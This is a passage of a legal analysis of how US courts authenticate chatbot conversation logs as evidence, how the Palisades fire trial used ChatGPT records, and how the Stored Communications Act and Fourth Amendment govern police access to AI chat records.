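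The UNC School of Government's *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence* (2026) treats authorship as a separate second step of authentication. Authorship is easiest to prove when a witness testifies to having written the message. Courts may also accept a recipient's testimony that the message came from a number or account the alleged author regularly used. Prosecutors can't get that testimony for a chatbot conversation, because it has no human recipient.

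### What Facebook's certificate proved in the Browne case

Tony Browne, of the US Virgin Islands, used a Facebook account called "Billy Button" to obtain explicit photographs from an 18-year-old woman, then used her account to reach four minors. He threatened to publish their pictures unless they met his demands. Facebook answered a search warrant with five chat logs and a certificate from its records custodian, the employee who vouches for the company's records. Rule 902(11) lets a party authenticate business records with such a certificate instead of a witness, and prosecutors argued that it covered the chats.

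Writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *USA v. Tony Browne* (2016), Judge Krause rejected that argument. The chats were relevant only if Browne and the victims had written them, but the custodian had attested only that messages passed between the named accounts. Courts also trust business records because businesses check and rely on them, and Facebook does not check or rely on what its users write. Krause compared the certificate to a postal receipt, which cannot confirm what a letter says.

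The court upheld the convictions anyway, because other evidence connected Browne to the chats. The victims described exchanges that matched the logs. Three of the victims whose chats were in evidence had arranged to meet "Button", and in court they identified Browne as the man who came. Browne admitted that the account was his and gave agents the password. "Button" had also told the minors that he was a plumber, that he lived at Browne's address and, once, that his name was Tony Browne.

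Browne testified that he had lent the phone to the 18-year-old and to a cousin, a claim similar to Dana's that Marco had used the laptop. But in one of the disputed chats, "Button" had twice given out the number of a second phone, which Browne admitted was also his.

Krause left open whether a certificate could authenticate just the times and account names. In *United States v. Hassan*, the Fourth Circuit had gone further and accepted a certificate for Facebook pages, although prosecutors had also traced the accounts to the defendants through IP addresses. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person certify records generated by an electronic process and data copied from a device. A certificate can replace a technician's testimony, but neither can establish who was typing.

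### Why a name and photograph were not enough in Vayner

In *United States v. Zhyltsou* (2014), which lawyers usually call *Vayner*, Judge Livingston dealt with a profile that looked even more personal than a chat log. Somebody had emailed a forged birth certificate from a Gmail address beginning "azmadeuz". Only one witness, Vladyslav Timku, directly connected Aliaksandr Zhyltsou with that address, and Timku had ordered the forgery and was cooperating with prosecutors. The prosecutors therefore showed the jury a printed profile from VK, a Russian social network, with Zhyltsou's name, his photograph, two of his workplaces and the Skype name "Azmadeuz".

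The Second Circuit threw out the conviction because prosecutors had no evidence that Zhyltsou had made the page. If they had found a flyer in the street with his Skype address on it, Livingston wrote, the trial judge would surely have required some evidence that it came from him. The agent who introduced the profile had used VK only to look at that page and did not know whether the site checked its users' identities. Timku had worked at both businesses on the profile, so he knew enough to have made it himself.

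Prosecutors first told the judge they were offering the profile only as a page that existed on the internet. In their closing argument, they told the jury it was Zhyltsou's own page, a claim that needed much more evidence.

Another of their clues had the same fault as the evidence against Jorge Molina. Someone closed the Gmail account two days after Zhyltsou met federal agents, which suggested that he owned it. But the agents had mainly questioned Timku that day, so the account could have belonged to either man.

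### The two decisions applied to Dana's log

Dana's sign-up details are like the VK profile because anyone could have typed them. Dana's conversation is like Browne's chats, except that OpenAI's own system wrote half of it, while Facebook only carried messages between other people. OpenAI's certificate is therefore better evidence of its system's replies than Facebook's was of anything in the chats.

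A prosecutor could try to extend this argument to the prompts. Krause quoted another court's distinction between transactions to which the record-keeper is a party and messages that customers send through a business. Dana's request went to OpenAI, which produced an email in response. A judge might therefore treat the whole conversation as a business record, but that still would not show who wrote the request.

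| Claim about the 9.40 conversation | What OpenAI's certificate could establish | What else the prosecutor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's account exchanged these messages | All of it | Nothing, unless the defence alleges tampering |
| They came from the flat | The IP address | The internet company's subscriber record |
| They came from Dana's laptop | A device name that anyone could copy | The laptop, with traces of the same session |
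| Dana typed the request | Nothing | Evidence about Dana, Marco and the lodger |
| The words came from a person, not a file | Only what OpenAI's labels record | The full text that the model received |

The fourth row is where the evidence in *Browne* would help most. The prosecutor would look for:

- an admission by Dana, or her password together with her agreement that nobody else knew it
- proof of where Marco and the lodger were at 9.40
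- signs on the laptop that Dana was using it a few minutes before and after
- details in the conversation that Dana knew and the other two did not
- evidence of who used the model's answer

The last item could serve the same purpose as the meetings that identified Browne. If the payroll email came from an address Dana controlled, or someone tried the stolen passwords from her phone, the prosecutor would have evidence that a borrowed laptop would not explain.

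### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. But under Rule 801(d)(2)(A), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it, so Browne's messages were admissible once prosecutors had shown that he probably wrote them.

Many prompts would fall outside the hearsay rule anyway, because a request for an email is not an assertion. The rule matters more for what people tell a chatbot about themselves, where it favors the prosecution. If Dana had written to ChatGPT that evening, "my brother keeps using my laptop", the prosecutor could use the message against her, but she generally could not offer it to prove that her brother was using the laptop. She would have to testify to that and face cross-examination.

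Chats between people other than the defendant are harder to admit. The fifth log in *Browne* was a conversation between two of the victims about an assault. Krause held that it was hearsay and that the trial judge should have excluded it, although the error did not affect the verdict because both women had testified to the same events. A text from Marco to the lodger saying that Dana wrote the payroll email would face the same hearsay objection.

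Courts usually admit the model's replies on one of two grounds. The first is that the hearsay rule covers statements by a person, and software isn't one. Social Media Blawg's *What Evidence is Real in a World of Digitally Altered Material?* cites a Tenth Circuit ruling that some spreadsheets appeared to be machine-generated and so were not hearsay. The second is that a prosecutor can offer a reply only to make the user's words understandable, as happened with the victims' messages to Browne. Jurors need to see the payroll email to understand what Dana asked for, and the prosecutor isn't offering it to prove that its contents are true.

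A safety flag is more troublesome because a prosecutor who offered OpenAI's "fraud" label to show that the conversation was fraudulent would be relying on software's judgement. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, described a draft change to Rule 901(b)(9) that would make parties show that AI output is reliable and describe the training data and software behind it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried considers this rule the wrong place to address the reliability of AI output and thinks rulemakers should repeal it. Prosecutors can avoid the problem by leaving the flag out and letting jurors read the conversation.

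### Expert witnesses and writing style

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony probably rests on enough facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for federal judges to consider, including whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Courts in some states consider only whether the field accepts the method. An examiner who reports what happened on a laptop at a particular time can usually meet these tests, but an expert who identifies a chat's author by writing style has more difficulty.

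US courts have admitted comparisons of writing style, but have sometimes limited what the expert may conclude. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI agent point out similarities between disputed writings and the defendant's known ones, but not say who wrote them. The judge was troubled that the method had no known error rate and no recognised standards. In 2011 an Illinois jury heard a linguist compare threatening messages with Christopher Coleman's writing, and convicted Coleman of murdering his family.

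Ordinary witnesses can also testify about writing style. Krause cited *United States v. Barnes*, in which a woman helped to authenticate the defendant's messages because she had seen him use Facebook and recognised his account and his way of writing. Krause also cited a Tenth Circuit ruling that prosecutors did not have to match a chat to the defendant's writing style if they had other evidence.

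No US judge appears to have ruled on stylometric software applied to chatbot prompts. A judge who applied *Daubert* would find published tests and, for some methods, calibrated scores, but no error rate for telling apart people who share an account. The most likely result is a compromise like the one in *Van Wyk*. A linguist might be allowed to tell the jury that both the payroll request and Marco's texts leave out apostrophes, but not that Marco wrote the request.

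### The Palisades fire trial

The best-known US trial to use ChatGPT records was an arson case. Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2025, a brush fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles. Firefighters put out the flames, but investigators concluded that the fire kept smouldering underground until strong winds revived it on 7 January as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. Federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver who had been on the hillside, with destroying property by fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and setting timber on fire.

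An investigator's affidavit in *United States v. Jonathan Rinderknecht* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, quotes three of Rinderknecht's ChatGPT prompts. He made a three-minute screen recording on his iPhone while coming down a hill and trying to call 911. During the call that connected, he typed, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes", apparently meaning "lit". ChatGPT answered yes and explained.

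This recording is very strong evidence of authorship. It shows the words appearing on his phone's screen while he was speaking to an operator on a call, and location data put the phone on the trail at the time. The affidavit also ties him to a November 2024 prompt, in which he told ChatGPT that he had burned his Bible, because he had told a relative the same thing that August.

Investigators collected far more than these three prompts. Michael Montevidoni, the lead agent, testified that he had gone through more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind*). His team had obtained more than 40 search warrants. Newsday reported that the digital records in evidence came from Rinderknecht's phone, email and other accounts. Santa Monica Daily Press reported that his devices held a ChatGPT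 image of a burning forest.

OpenAI may have supplied some of the chats too. Agents seized his devices in late January 2025, but Montevidoni also described prompts from that summer, which could not have been on those devices. The later prompts must have come from OpenAI, a device agents obtained later, or someone signing in to the account. The affidavit doesn't mention any records from OpenAI.

Nobody seems to have disputed that Rinderknecht wrote the chats. The argument was about what they showed.

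| Chat | What tied it to Rinderknecht | What investigators took it to show | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about cigarettes, during the 911 call | His own screen recording | He was inventing an innocent cause | He feared that he had caused the fire |
| Burned Bible, November 2024 | His message to a relative | He had enjoyed burning something | He was writing about religion |
| Painting with a burning forest, July 2024 | An image on his devices | Anger at the rich, and an interest in fire | He was criticising inequality |
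| Home address of DoorDash's chief executive, summer 2025 | Unclear | He was willing to attack the rich | He wrote it months after the fire |

Prosecutors in the LA fire case argued that the defendant wanted revenge on society. Jurors heard that he had asked ChatGPT why he was so angry all the time. They also heard that he swore at the chatbot when it told him the pictures he wanted were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). ChatGPT's refusals in that exchange mattered only because they explained his reaction.

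On 10 June 2026, while Montevidoni was describing the chats, Judge Anne Hwang gave the jury a limiting instruction, which restricts how jurors may use a piece of evidence. Luciano-Adams reported that jurors could consider the ChatGPT records, searches and viewing habits only for motive, state of mind or intent, not as evidence of the central arson claims. Courts limit evidence this way because people tend to convict someone they have come to dislike. Two days later, Hwang reprimanded the lawyers for letting other witnesses speculate about the defendant's character.

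The defence conceded that Rinderknecht had been on the hillside and had seen the flames, but argued that New Year fireworks started the fire and that he had called 911 more than a dozen times to report it. On 26 June the jury deadlocked and Hwang declared a mistrial. Ten jurors voted to acquit and two to convict, according to *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* by Hannah, Watt and Andone.

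One juror said she did not believe the ChatGPT logs proved anything, since she talked to the chatbot all the time herself. She was angry that prosecutors had presented the defendant's use of it as a character flaw. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) took her comments from a local television report. The law professor Laurie Levenson told the Daily Journal that prosecutors had probably expected the chats to be very persuasive (*Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution*, 2026).

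The juror had a good statistical point. If, to use an invented figure, one in every thousand things an innocent person types to a chatbot would sound sinister in court, an innocent person with 8,000 interactions would have typed about eight such remarks, which prosecutors could present as evidence. To judge those remarks fairly, jurors would need to know how often people who never start fires write similar things.

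The jury also deadlocked for reasons other than the chats. Insurance Journal's *LA Palisades Fire Jury Fails to Reach Verdict in Arson Trial* (2026) quotes a juror who found too little evidence that Rinderknecht had started the first fire. She also thought that, even if he had, he should not be held responsible for the whole disaster when others had been negligent.

A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on both arson counts on 20 November 2026, after a 14-day retrial, and Hwang is due to sentence him on 17 March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). The cigarette question may have mattered less to the jury than that headline suggests. Eastman's *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026) reported that jurors named his own testimony as key evidence. The second jury may also have heard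 less about firefighters' missteps, since Firehouse's *Jurors in Retrial of Palisades Arson Suspect May Not Hear* (2026) reported in October that this evidence might be kept out. Given these differences between the trials, the conviction is weak evidence that the second jury found the chats more convincing than the first did.

### What a contested case would have to settle

No US court appears to have decided a serious dispute over who typed a chatbot conversation, although trial judges may have ruled on such objections without publishing an opinion. Defendants often have better arguments than denying authorship. In a 2026 federal case in New York, the defence claimed that legal privilege protected a man's conversations with Claude, which makes sense only if he wrote them. More cases are coming, and some may raise the question of authorship. Prosecutors in Tennessee have already presented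 ChatGPT messages at a hearing in the murder case against the former American football player Darron Lee, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Messages Used as Evidence in First-Degree Murder Charges*.

A useful test case would involve a defendant like Dana, who admits the account is hers, denies writing one conversation and lives with someone who could have written it. The judge would first have to decide whether two years of ordinary use is enough to let the jury consider that conversation as hers. *Browne* suggests that owning the account counts for a lot, but Browne's victims had met him. *Vayner* suggests that personal details count for little if someone else close to the defendant knew them, as Marco would.

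The court would also have to decide who must prove where the text came from. If Dana says her agent took its instructions from an invoice, the prosecutor might reply that she has no evidence. But any evidence is probably in OpenAI's records, not on her laptop. It would be fairer to make the prosecutor obtain the full text the model received before presenting any of it as Dana's words.

Finally, the defence would need the log early enough to examine it. Zhyltsou's lawyers did not receive the VK page before the trial, so they had no chance to investigate who had made it. Livingston was inclined to agree that this may have harmed their strategy, though the court did not need to decide this. Dana's lawyer would need weeks with an examiner to compare OpenAI's records with the laptop.

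## What US law requires before police can obtain chat records

If OpenAI does not volunteer the payroll conversation, detectives have to compel the company to hand it over. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, limit how they can do that. Judges have applied both to email and phone records for decades but have only begun to apply them to chatbots. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT.

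### Which records need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when companies usually held a customer's messages only briefly. Pell and Salgado (2024) write in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that email users then had to download their messages within perhaps 30 days or lose them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee worried that the Constitution might not protect data that a computer company controlled.

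The Stored Communications Act covers providers of two kinds of service, and one company can provide both. An electronic communication service (ECS), such as email, lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service (RCS), such as cloud storage, offers the public computer storage or processing.

Section 2703 of the Act sets the requirements US police must meet to force either kind of provider to disclose records. The requirements are stricter for more revealing records.

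| Records | Examples from Dana's account | What police need | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber information | Name, email address, payment details, login times, IP addresses | Subpoena | That the records are relevant to an investigation; usually no judge approves it in advance |
| Other non-content records | Device details, settings, features used | Court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material |
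| Content | Prompts, responses, uploaded files | Search warrant | Probable cause |

The last row is stricter than the Act's text, which lets police obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order if they notify the user. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that people reasonably expect their email to be private, so police need a warrant to get it from the provider. Federal prosecutors have generally obtained warrants for content since then, and OpenAI requires one. Pfefferkorn points out that xAI's looser policy asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

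The Act also helps classify safety flags, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic places in either group. It defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A "fraud" label reveals what the conversation was about, so police should probably get a warrant before requesting it.

While police prepare an application, section 2703(f) lets them require a provider to preserve the records it already holds for 90 days, and they can renew the request for another 90, all without a judge's approval. This matters for chat logs because the retention periods are short. If Dana deleted the payroll conversation that night and OpenAI erased it after 30 days, the hospital would have to notice the fraud and police would have to send the request within those 30 days.

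### What a provider may disclose without an order

The Act also bars a company that serves the public from voluntarily disclosing the content of its users' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. Pell and Salgado argue that the list of exceptions is complete, because Congress listed even the obvious ones, such as delivering a message to its addressee.

The emergency exception is the most useful one for AI companies. A provider may give content to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Anthropic's report about the threat to the sheriff's office and OpenAI's report about the plan to kill an ex-girlfriend both appear to fit this exception. OpenAI's referral rule before Tumbler Ridge was close to the legal test. The looser rule that replaced it is more likely to produce reports about real but non-urgent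 dangers, and some of those reports could violate the SCA if it covers ChatGPT.

A payroll email doesn't put anyone's life in danger, so OpenAI would need a different exception to send Dana's chat to the police. One covers content that a provider found inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, but a discovery is hard to call inadvertent when the company's software was looking for fraud. Another covers disclosure with the user's consent, and OpenAI could argue that Dana consented by accepting its privacy policy. A third lets a provider disclose content to protect its own rights and property, which fits a case like the alleged copying of Claude better than a fraud against a hospital.

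A provider may share non-content records with almost anyone except a US government agency, which needs legal process or an exception. An AI company that finds a hacking group can therefore pass the group's IP addresses to a security firm, but generally not its prompts.

The ban on disclosure applies only to services offered to the public, so if Dana had used her work account, her employer could usually give police its own copy of the conversation without a warrant.

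The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its users' chats on its own initiative. Police can generally look at whatever the company's staff have already seen, but they may need a warrant to go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images in a man's email to known child abuse images and reported them, and an agent opened the files without a warrant. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held the search unlawful because no Google employee had viewed those files. By the same reasoning, it is legally safer for police to read a chat reported by Anthropic without a warrant if an Anthropic employee read it before reporting it.

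### Whether a chatbot company is a covered provider

These rules depend on whether an AI company is an ECS, an RCS or both. Pfefferkorn thinks the answer is clear. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange of information between a browser and a website's server as an electronic communication, although there is no person at the other end. Courts have disagreed more about which parts count as content, but they have included search queries and information typed into online forms. A prompt looks much like a search query, and a response conveys the substance of the exchange just as clearly.

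Pell and Salgado listed AI prompts as content in 2024. In a later paper that Pfefferkorn summarises, they argue from the legislative history that a prompt is a communication even when no second person receives it, and that AI companies are at least RCS providers. RCS is probably the better of the two labels. In 1986, businesses sent records to distant computers for processing and got the results back, much as Dana did when she asked ChatGPT for an email.

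The federal government has apparently made the same assumption. The agent who wrote the affidavit for the Maine warrant relied on the SCA and cited its provisions on both kinds of provider without saying which applied. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the paragraph from his usual template, so it is weak evidence of a considered policy. The warrant that the FBI served on xAI in the Grok case is sealed, so it is unclear whether agents used the SCA there too.

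However, courts have often refused to treat a company as an ECS merely because it exchanges messages with its own customers. In *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2005), passengers had typed their details into the airline's website. A federal judge in New York held that JetBlue was neither an ECS nor an RCS, because it sold flights and only used the internet to do so. OpenAI can reply that, unlike JetBlue, it sells text processing as its service. But Dana was writing only to OpenAI, whereas an email company carries messages between other people.

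This difference could greatly weaken the Act, because a provider may disclose content with the consent of either the sender or the intended recipient. If OpenAI is the recipient of Dana's prompt, it could consent to its own disclosure. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites supports the claim that a prompt is a communication, but it gives little support to the claim that the Act stops the company receiving the prompt from disclosing it. The argument that OpenAI is an RCS avoids this problem because it treats Dana as a customer who sent text for processing, not as somebody writing to OpenAI.

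### What Judge Corley decided

The 3 December order came from the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations sealed in the court's files. US courts presume that their records are public, so a party that wants secrecy has to justify it. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden", according to The Canadian Press.

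Besides the SCA, OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy. Corley noted that neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and the province, which is itself suing OpenAI, opposed sealing. She added that the press had already published many of the conversations. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for passages containing advice on making explosives and other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked her to withhold.

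Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. Her finding concerns only what OpenAI showed in that dispute, so a company with a fuller argument might persuade another judge. Her order doesn't bind other courts. She was deciding whether the public could read documents already in a court's files, not whether police could demand a user's chats or whether OpenAI could hand them over without being asked.

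Still, OpenAI had a strong incentive to argue the point well, and it lost. Lawyers seeking chat logs from an AI company will cite the order, and the company will have to explain which kind of provider it is.

### Companies that use their customers' content

Even if an AI company persuaded a court that it is an ECS or an RCS, it could still lose the SCA's protection in California because of a murder case. Prosecutors in San Diego charged Adrian Pina with killing his brother Samuel. Pina's lawyers planned to argue self-defence and wanted evidence that Samuel was violent, so they subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of his posts and messages on Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram. Both companies replied that the SCA prohibited them from handing over content to a defendant.

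In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled against Snap and Meta, holding that their ability to access and use their customers' information for their own business "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". Pell and Salgado explain the court's reasoning. The Stored Communications Act protects content held by an electronic communication service only while it is in "electronic storage", which includes backup storage, and the court held that Snap and Meta also kept the messages for profit. The Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the company keeps it "solely" to provide storage or processing, and the court held that the companies also kept it for advertising and product improvement.

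Pell and Salgado think both halves of this argument are wrong. The definition of electronic storage doesn't require backup to be the only purpose, and two federal appeals courts have held that keeping messages so that users can read them again counts as backup. Almost everything a business does is partly for profit, so under the reading Pell and Salgado reject, an email company's users could lose the Act's protection because the company scanned attachments for malware.

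Pell and Salgado are less convincing on the remote computing service (RCS) half, where their reading has to give effect to the word "solely." The Act applies the "solely" condition "if the provider is not authorized" to access the content in order to provide other services. They read this to mean that content stays protected when the user has given the provider wider access. The grammar allows that reading, but it would be strange for Congress to put a company under a stricter duty because it had permission to do more with the data.

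The theory would have a large effect on consumer chatbots. OpenAI may use ordinary ChatGPT conversations to train its models unless the user opts out, but it does not train on business customers' data by default. Scanning Dana's chats for malware is arguably part of the service she signed up for, but training a future model on them is much harder to describe as processing on her behalf. If courts adopted the theory, the hospital's business account could be protected while Dana's free one was not.

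The case has no final outcome. The California Supreme Court agreed to review it in September 2024, so the appeal court's ruling no longer binds trial judges. *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026), a post on At the Lectern, a law firm's blog about the court, listed it among the oldest cases awaiting argument as of 8 September 2026. One side had filed another brief in August, but the court had not yet sent the letter that tells lawyers to prepare for a hearing.

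Groups that often agree took different sides in their briefs. ACLU of Northern California (2025) supported Snap and Meta to protect users' privacy. The defence lawyers' association NACDL was more concerned about people accused of crimes, and its *Snap v. Pina* (2025) argues that the Stored Communications Act does not give providers an unqualified privilege to withhold evidence. MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025) quotes the companies' reply that every court to consider the matter has held that the Act blocks subpoenas for "covered" communications. By calling the communications "covered", the companies assume the point that the appeal court had decided against them.

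### What would change if the Act did not apply

If other courts agreed that the SCA doesn't cover ChatGPT, police could still get Dana's name and IP address with a subpoena, as they can now. The SCA's rules would no longer apply to her prompts, and whether police needed a warrant for them would depend on the Fourth Amendment, state law and OpenAI's own policy, which OpenAI can change at any time.

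Police would also lose some useful powers if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) did not cover AI companies. A judge in Maine can issue an SCA warrant for records held by a company in California, but an ordinary federal search warrant usually reaches only property in the judge's district. Police could also no longer use the Act to make an AI company preserve records. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, adds that the Act's definitions of ECS and RCS also affect section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which US agencies use to collect foreigners' communications. The federal government therefore has its own reasons for wanting the definitions to include AI companies.

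OpenAI would be freer to disclose chats voluntarily. It could report the payroll conversation to the police without relying on an exception, though its promises to users and other privacy laws would still apply. It could also sell or share conversations, which Pell and Salgado thought would be among the worst results of the *Snap* ruling. Few AI companies would want the bad publicity, but a failing company with a large store of chats might sell them anyway.

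Private litigants could also obtain chats more easily if the Stored Communications Act didn't cover them. Courts generally read the Act as barring providers from disclosing content in response to a civil subpoena. Yet the judges in The New York Times' lawsuit ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the Act unless it doesn't cover ChatGPT or an exception applies.

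People accused of a crime might gain the most from other people's chat records. Suppose Marco had his own ChatGPT account and had asked it, a week earlier, how hospitals pay their staff. That chat could help clear Dana, but if the SCA applies, her lawyer can't obtain it from OpenAI with a subpoena. Police could get a warrant for it, but they may not want to look for evidence that helps the defence. In Pina's case, the prosecutor could have ended the dispute by applying for a warrant for Samuel's messages, but chose not to. The SCA would therefore protect Marco's privacy but could keep Dana from getting evidence about which of them wrote the payroll email.

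### Whether typing a prompt gives up privacy

The Fourth Amendment applies regardless of any change to the SCA, but only when police conduct a search or seizure. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a company cannot reasonably expect it to stay private, so police who get it from the company have not searched that person. In 1976, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank customer's records. On a broad reading, the rule would leave almost everything in a provider log without Fourth Amendment protection.

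The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had used an SCA court order (the middle row of the table) to get 127 days of records showing which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that people don't really choose to share this information, because phones create the records automatically and modern life is hard without a phone. The records also let police trace months of a person's past movements and learn about their family, politics, religion and sex life.

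Chat logs are at least as revealing as location records, and police can look back through them in the same way. The argument that people have little choice about creating the records is weaker for chat logs, because users write their own prompts and can still live without a chatbot more easily than without a phone. Judge Stein also relied on users' choice to share their chats in The New York Times' lawsuit, and the law firm Jones Walker called that point fatal to OpenAI's privacy objection. However, he was deciding a dispute between companies over evidence, not a case about a police search.

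*Warshak* is the best answer to the argument that users lose protection by choosing to share their chats with a company that can read them. Email users also choose to write messages that their provider can read, but the Sixth Circuit compared the provider to a post office that carries sealed letters. Courts will probably follow *Warshak* if they see OpenAI as a carrier or storage company, but may not if they see it as the recipient of the messages. Lawyers disagree about the SCA over the same question. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that no federal court appeared to have decided whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

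On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on a geofence warrant in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had used the warrant to ask Google for data on every phone within 150 metres over one hour, and Google first returned data on 19 accounts. The Court held that obtaining phone location data in this way is a search, but left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

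The ruling makes it harder to argue that people lose all Fourth Amendment protection by giving data to a technology company, but it doesn't settle whether chats are protected. Pfefferkorn had predicted that whoever lost in *Chatrie* would look for ways to argue that the next case was different, and many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly when they considered other kinds of surveillance. A prosecutor can argue that Dana typed her prompts on purpose, whereas a phone records its location automatically.

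Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would probably not extend Fourth Amendment protection to names, login times and IP addresses, because federal appeals courts have repeatedly held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in such subscriber records. Police can therefore easily get the records that tie a conversation to an account, but they are likely to need a warrant for the text that might show which person was using the account.

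### One distinctive prompt and one common question

A reverse prompt warrant has to meet the same requirements as any other warrant. Police have to show probable cause and describe the records precisely enough to prevent what courts call "general, exploratory rummaging".

The Maine warrant described one account by a prompt about Sherlock Holmes and two long replies. Dana's case would be almost as simple. ChatGPT wrote the payroll email, so police could ask OpenAI for any account that received that exact text in the days before the email reached the hospital. Unless somebody had rewritten the email before sending it, the search would almost certainly find only one account.

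A common question produces a very different result. Suppose police had no copy of the email and asked instead for every account that had requested a payroll message to staff that week. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 30,000 accounts had done so and that one in 500 of them had connected from the hospital's city. That leaves 60 accounts. If the culprit is among them, the chance that any particular account is the right one is

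1 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7%.

Police would then have the names of 59 people who probably work in payroll. The question about fires and cigarettes in the Palisades case would be just as bad a starting point, because smokers, tenants and people filling in insurance claims might all ask it.

Prosecutors can reply that a warrant doesn't require probable cause against each person on the list, only a fair probability that the list contains evidence. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court considered a warrant to Google for everyone who had searched for the address of a Denver house in the 15 days before an arson there killed five people. The court held that the state's constitution protects search histories. It assumed that the warrant lacked probable cause specific to the defendant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025),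 the lead opinion in Pennsylvania's highest court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, partly because users know that companies collect them.

A narrow request might also be unlawful because a provider may have to search everybody's chats to find one matching account. In 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits, stressing that Google had to search hundreds of millions of accounts to comply. On that reasoning, the Maine warrant would be unlawful too, however distinctive the prompt was.

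This seems too strict when the software returns only one account and no person sees the others. Every warrant for a named customer also requires a company to search its list of customers. But searching for a prompt tests the text of millions of private conversations, while searching a list of names reveals nothing about what customers wrote. A sensible test would be how many accounts police expect to match and why they expect that number. Police could estimate the number before they apply for a warrant, and they could ask the provider to report how many accounts match before it reveals any names.

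The SCA may be a further obstacle. Pfefferkorn reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the Act probably doesn't authorise any reverse searches. One possible reason is that it lets police demand records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, and police seeking a reverse warrant haven't yet identified one. If Ohm is right and the Act covers ChatGPT, it would bar OpenAI from answering these warrants. OpenAI requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, which gives it grounds to refuse the 60-account version, but a judge could overrule that policy.

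### How often governments ask

The figures below come from the companies' own transparency pages. They include requests from governments outside the United States, so they don't show how many requests the SCA governs.

| Company | Period | Non-content | Content | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2024 | — | — | About 35 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | — | — | 71 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 299 |
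| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 766 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 22 |

OpenAI also received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In an emergency request, police ask for records without a warrant, and the company may choose whether to disclose them.

Content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled between the last two periods, but non-content requests nearly tripled, so the share that asked for content fell from 25% to 19%. Police may ask for content less often partly because the legal requirements differ. A detective can get a name and an IP address with a subpoena, and may then find the chats on the suspect's phone. For the roughly four in five requests that didn't ask for content, a judge may never have considered whether the police had good reason to ask. These figures don't show how many requests were reverse prompt warrants.

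### What would settle the law

Criminal defendants would normally challenge these searches, but they have little reason to bring a claim under the SCA, since a court won't exclude evidence merely because police or a provider broke the Act. A court can exclude evidence for a Fourth Amendment violation, but not if the police reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid, as in *Seymour*. The Maine case is a poor test because the agents found their suspect without OpenAI's spreadsheet, so there may be nothing to exclude. People whose chats a provider searched without finding a match will usually never learn of the search.

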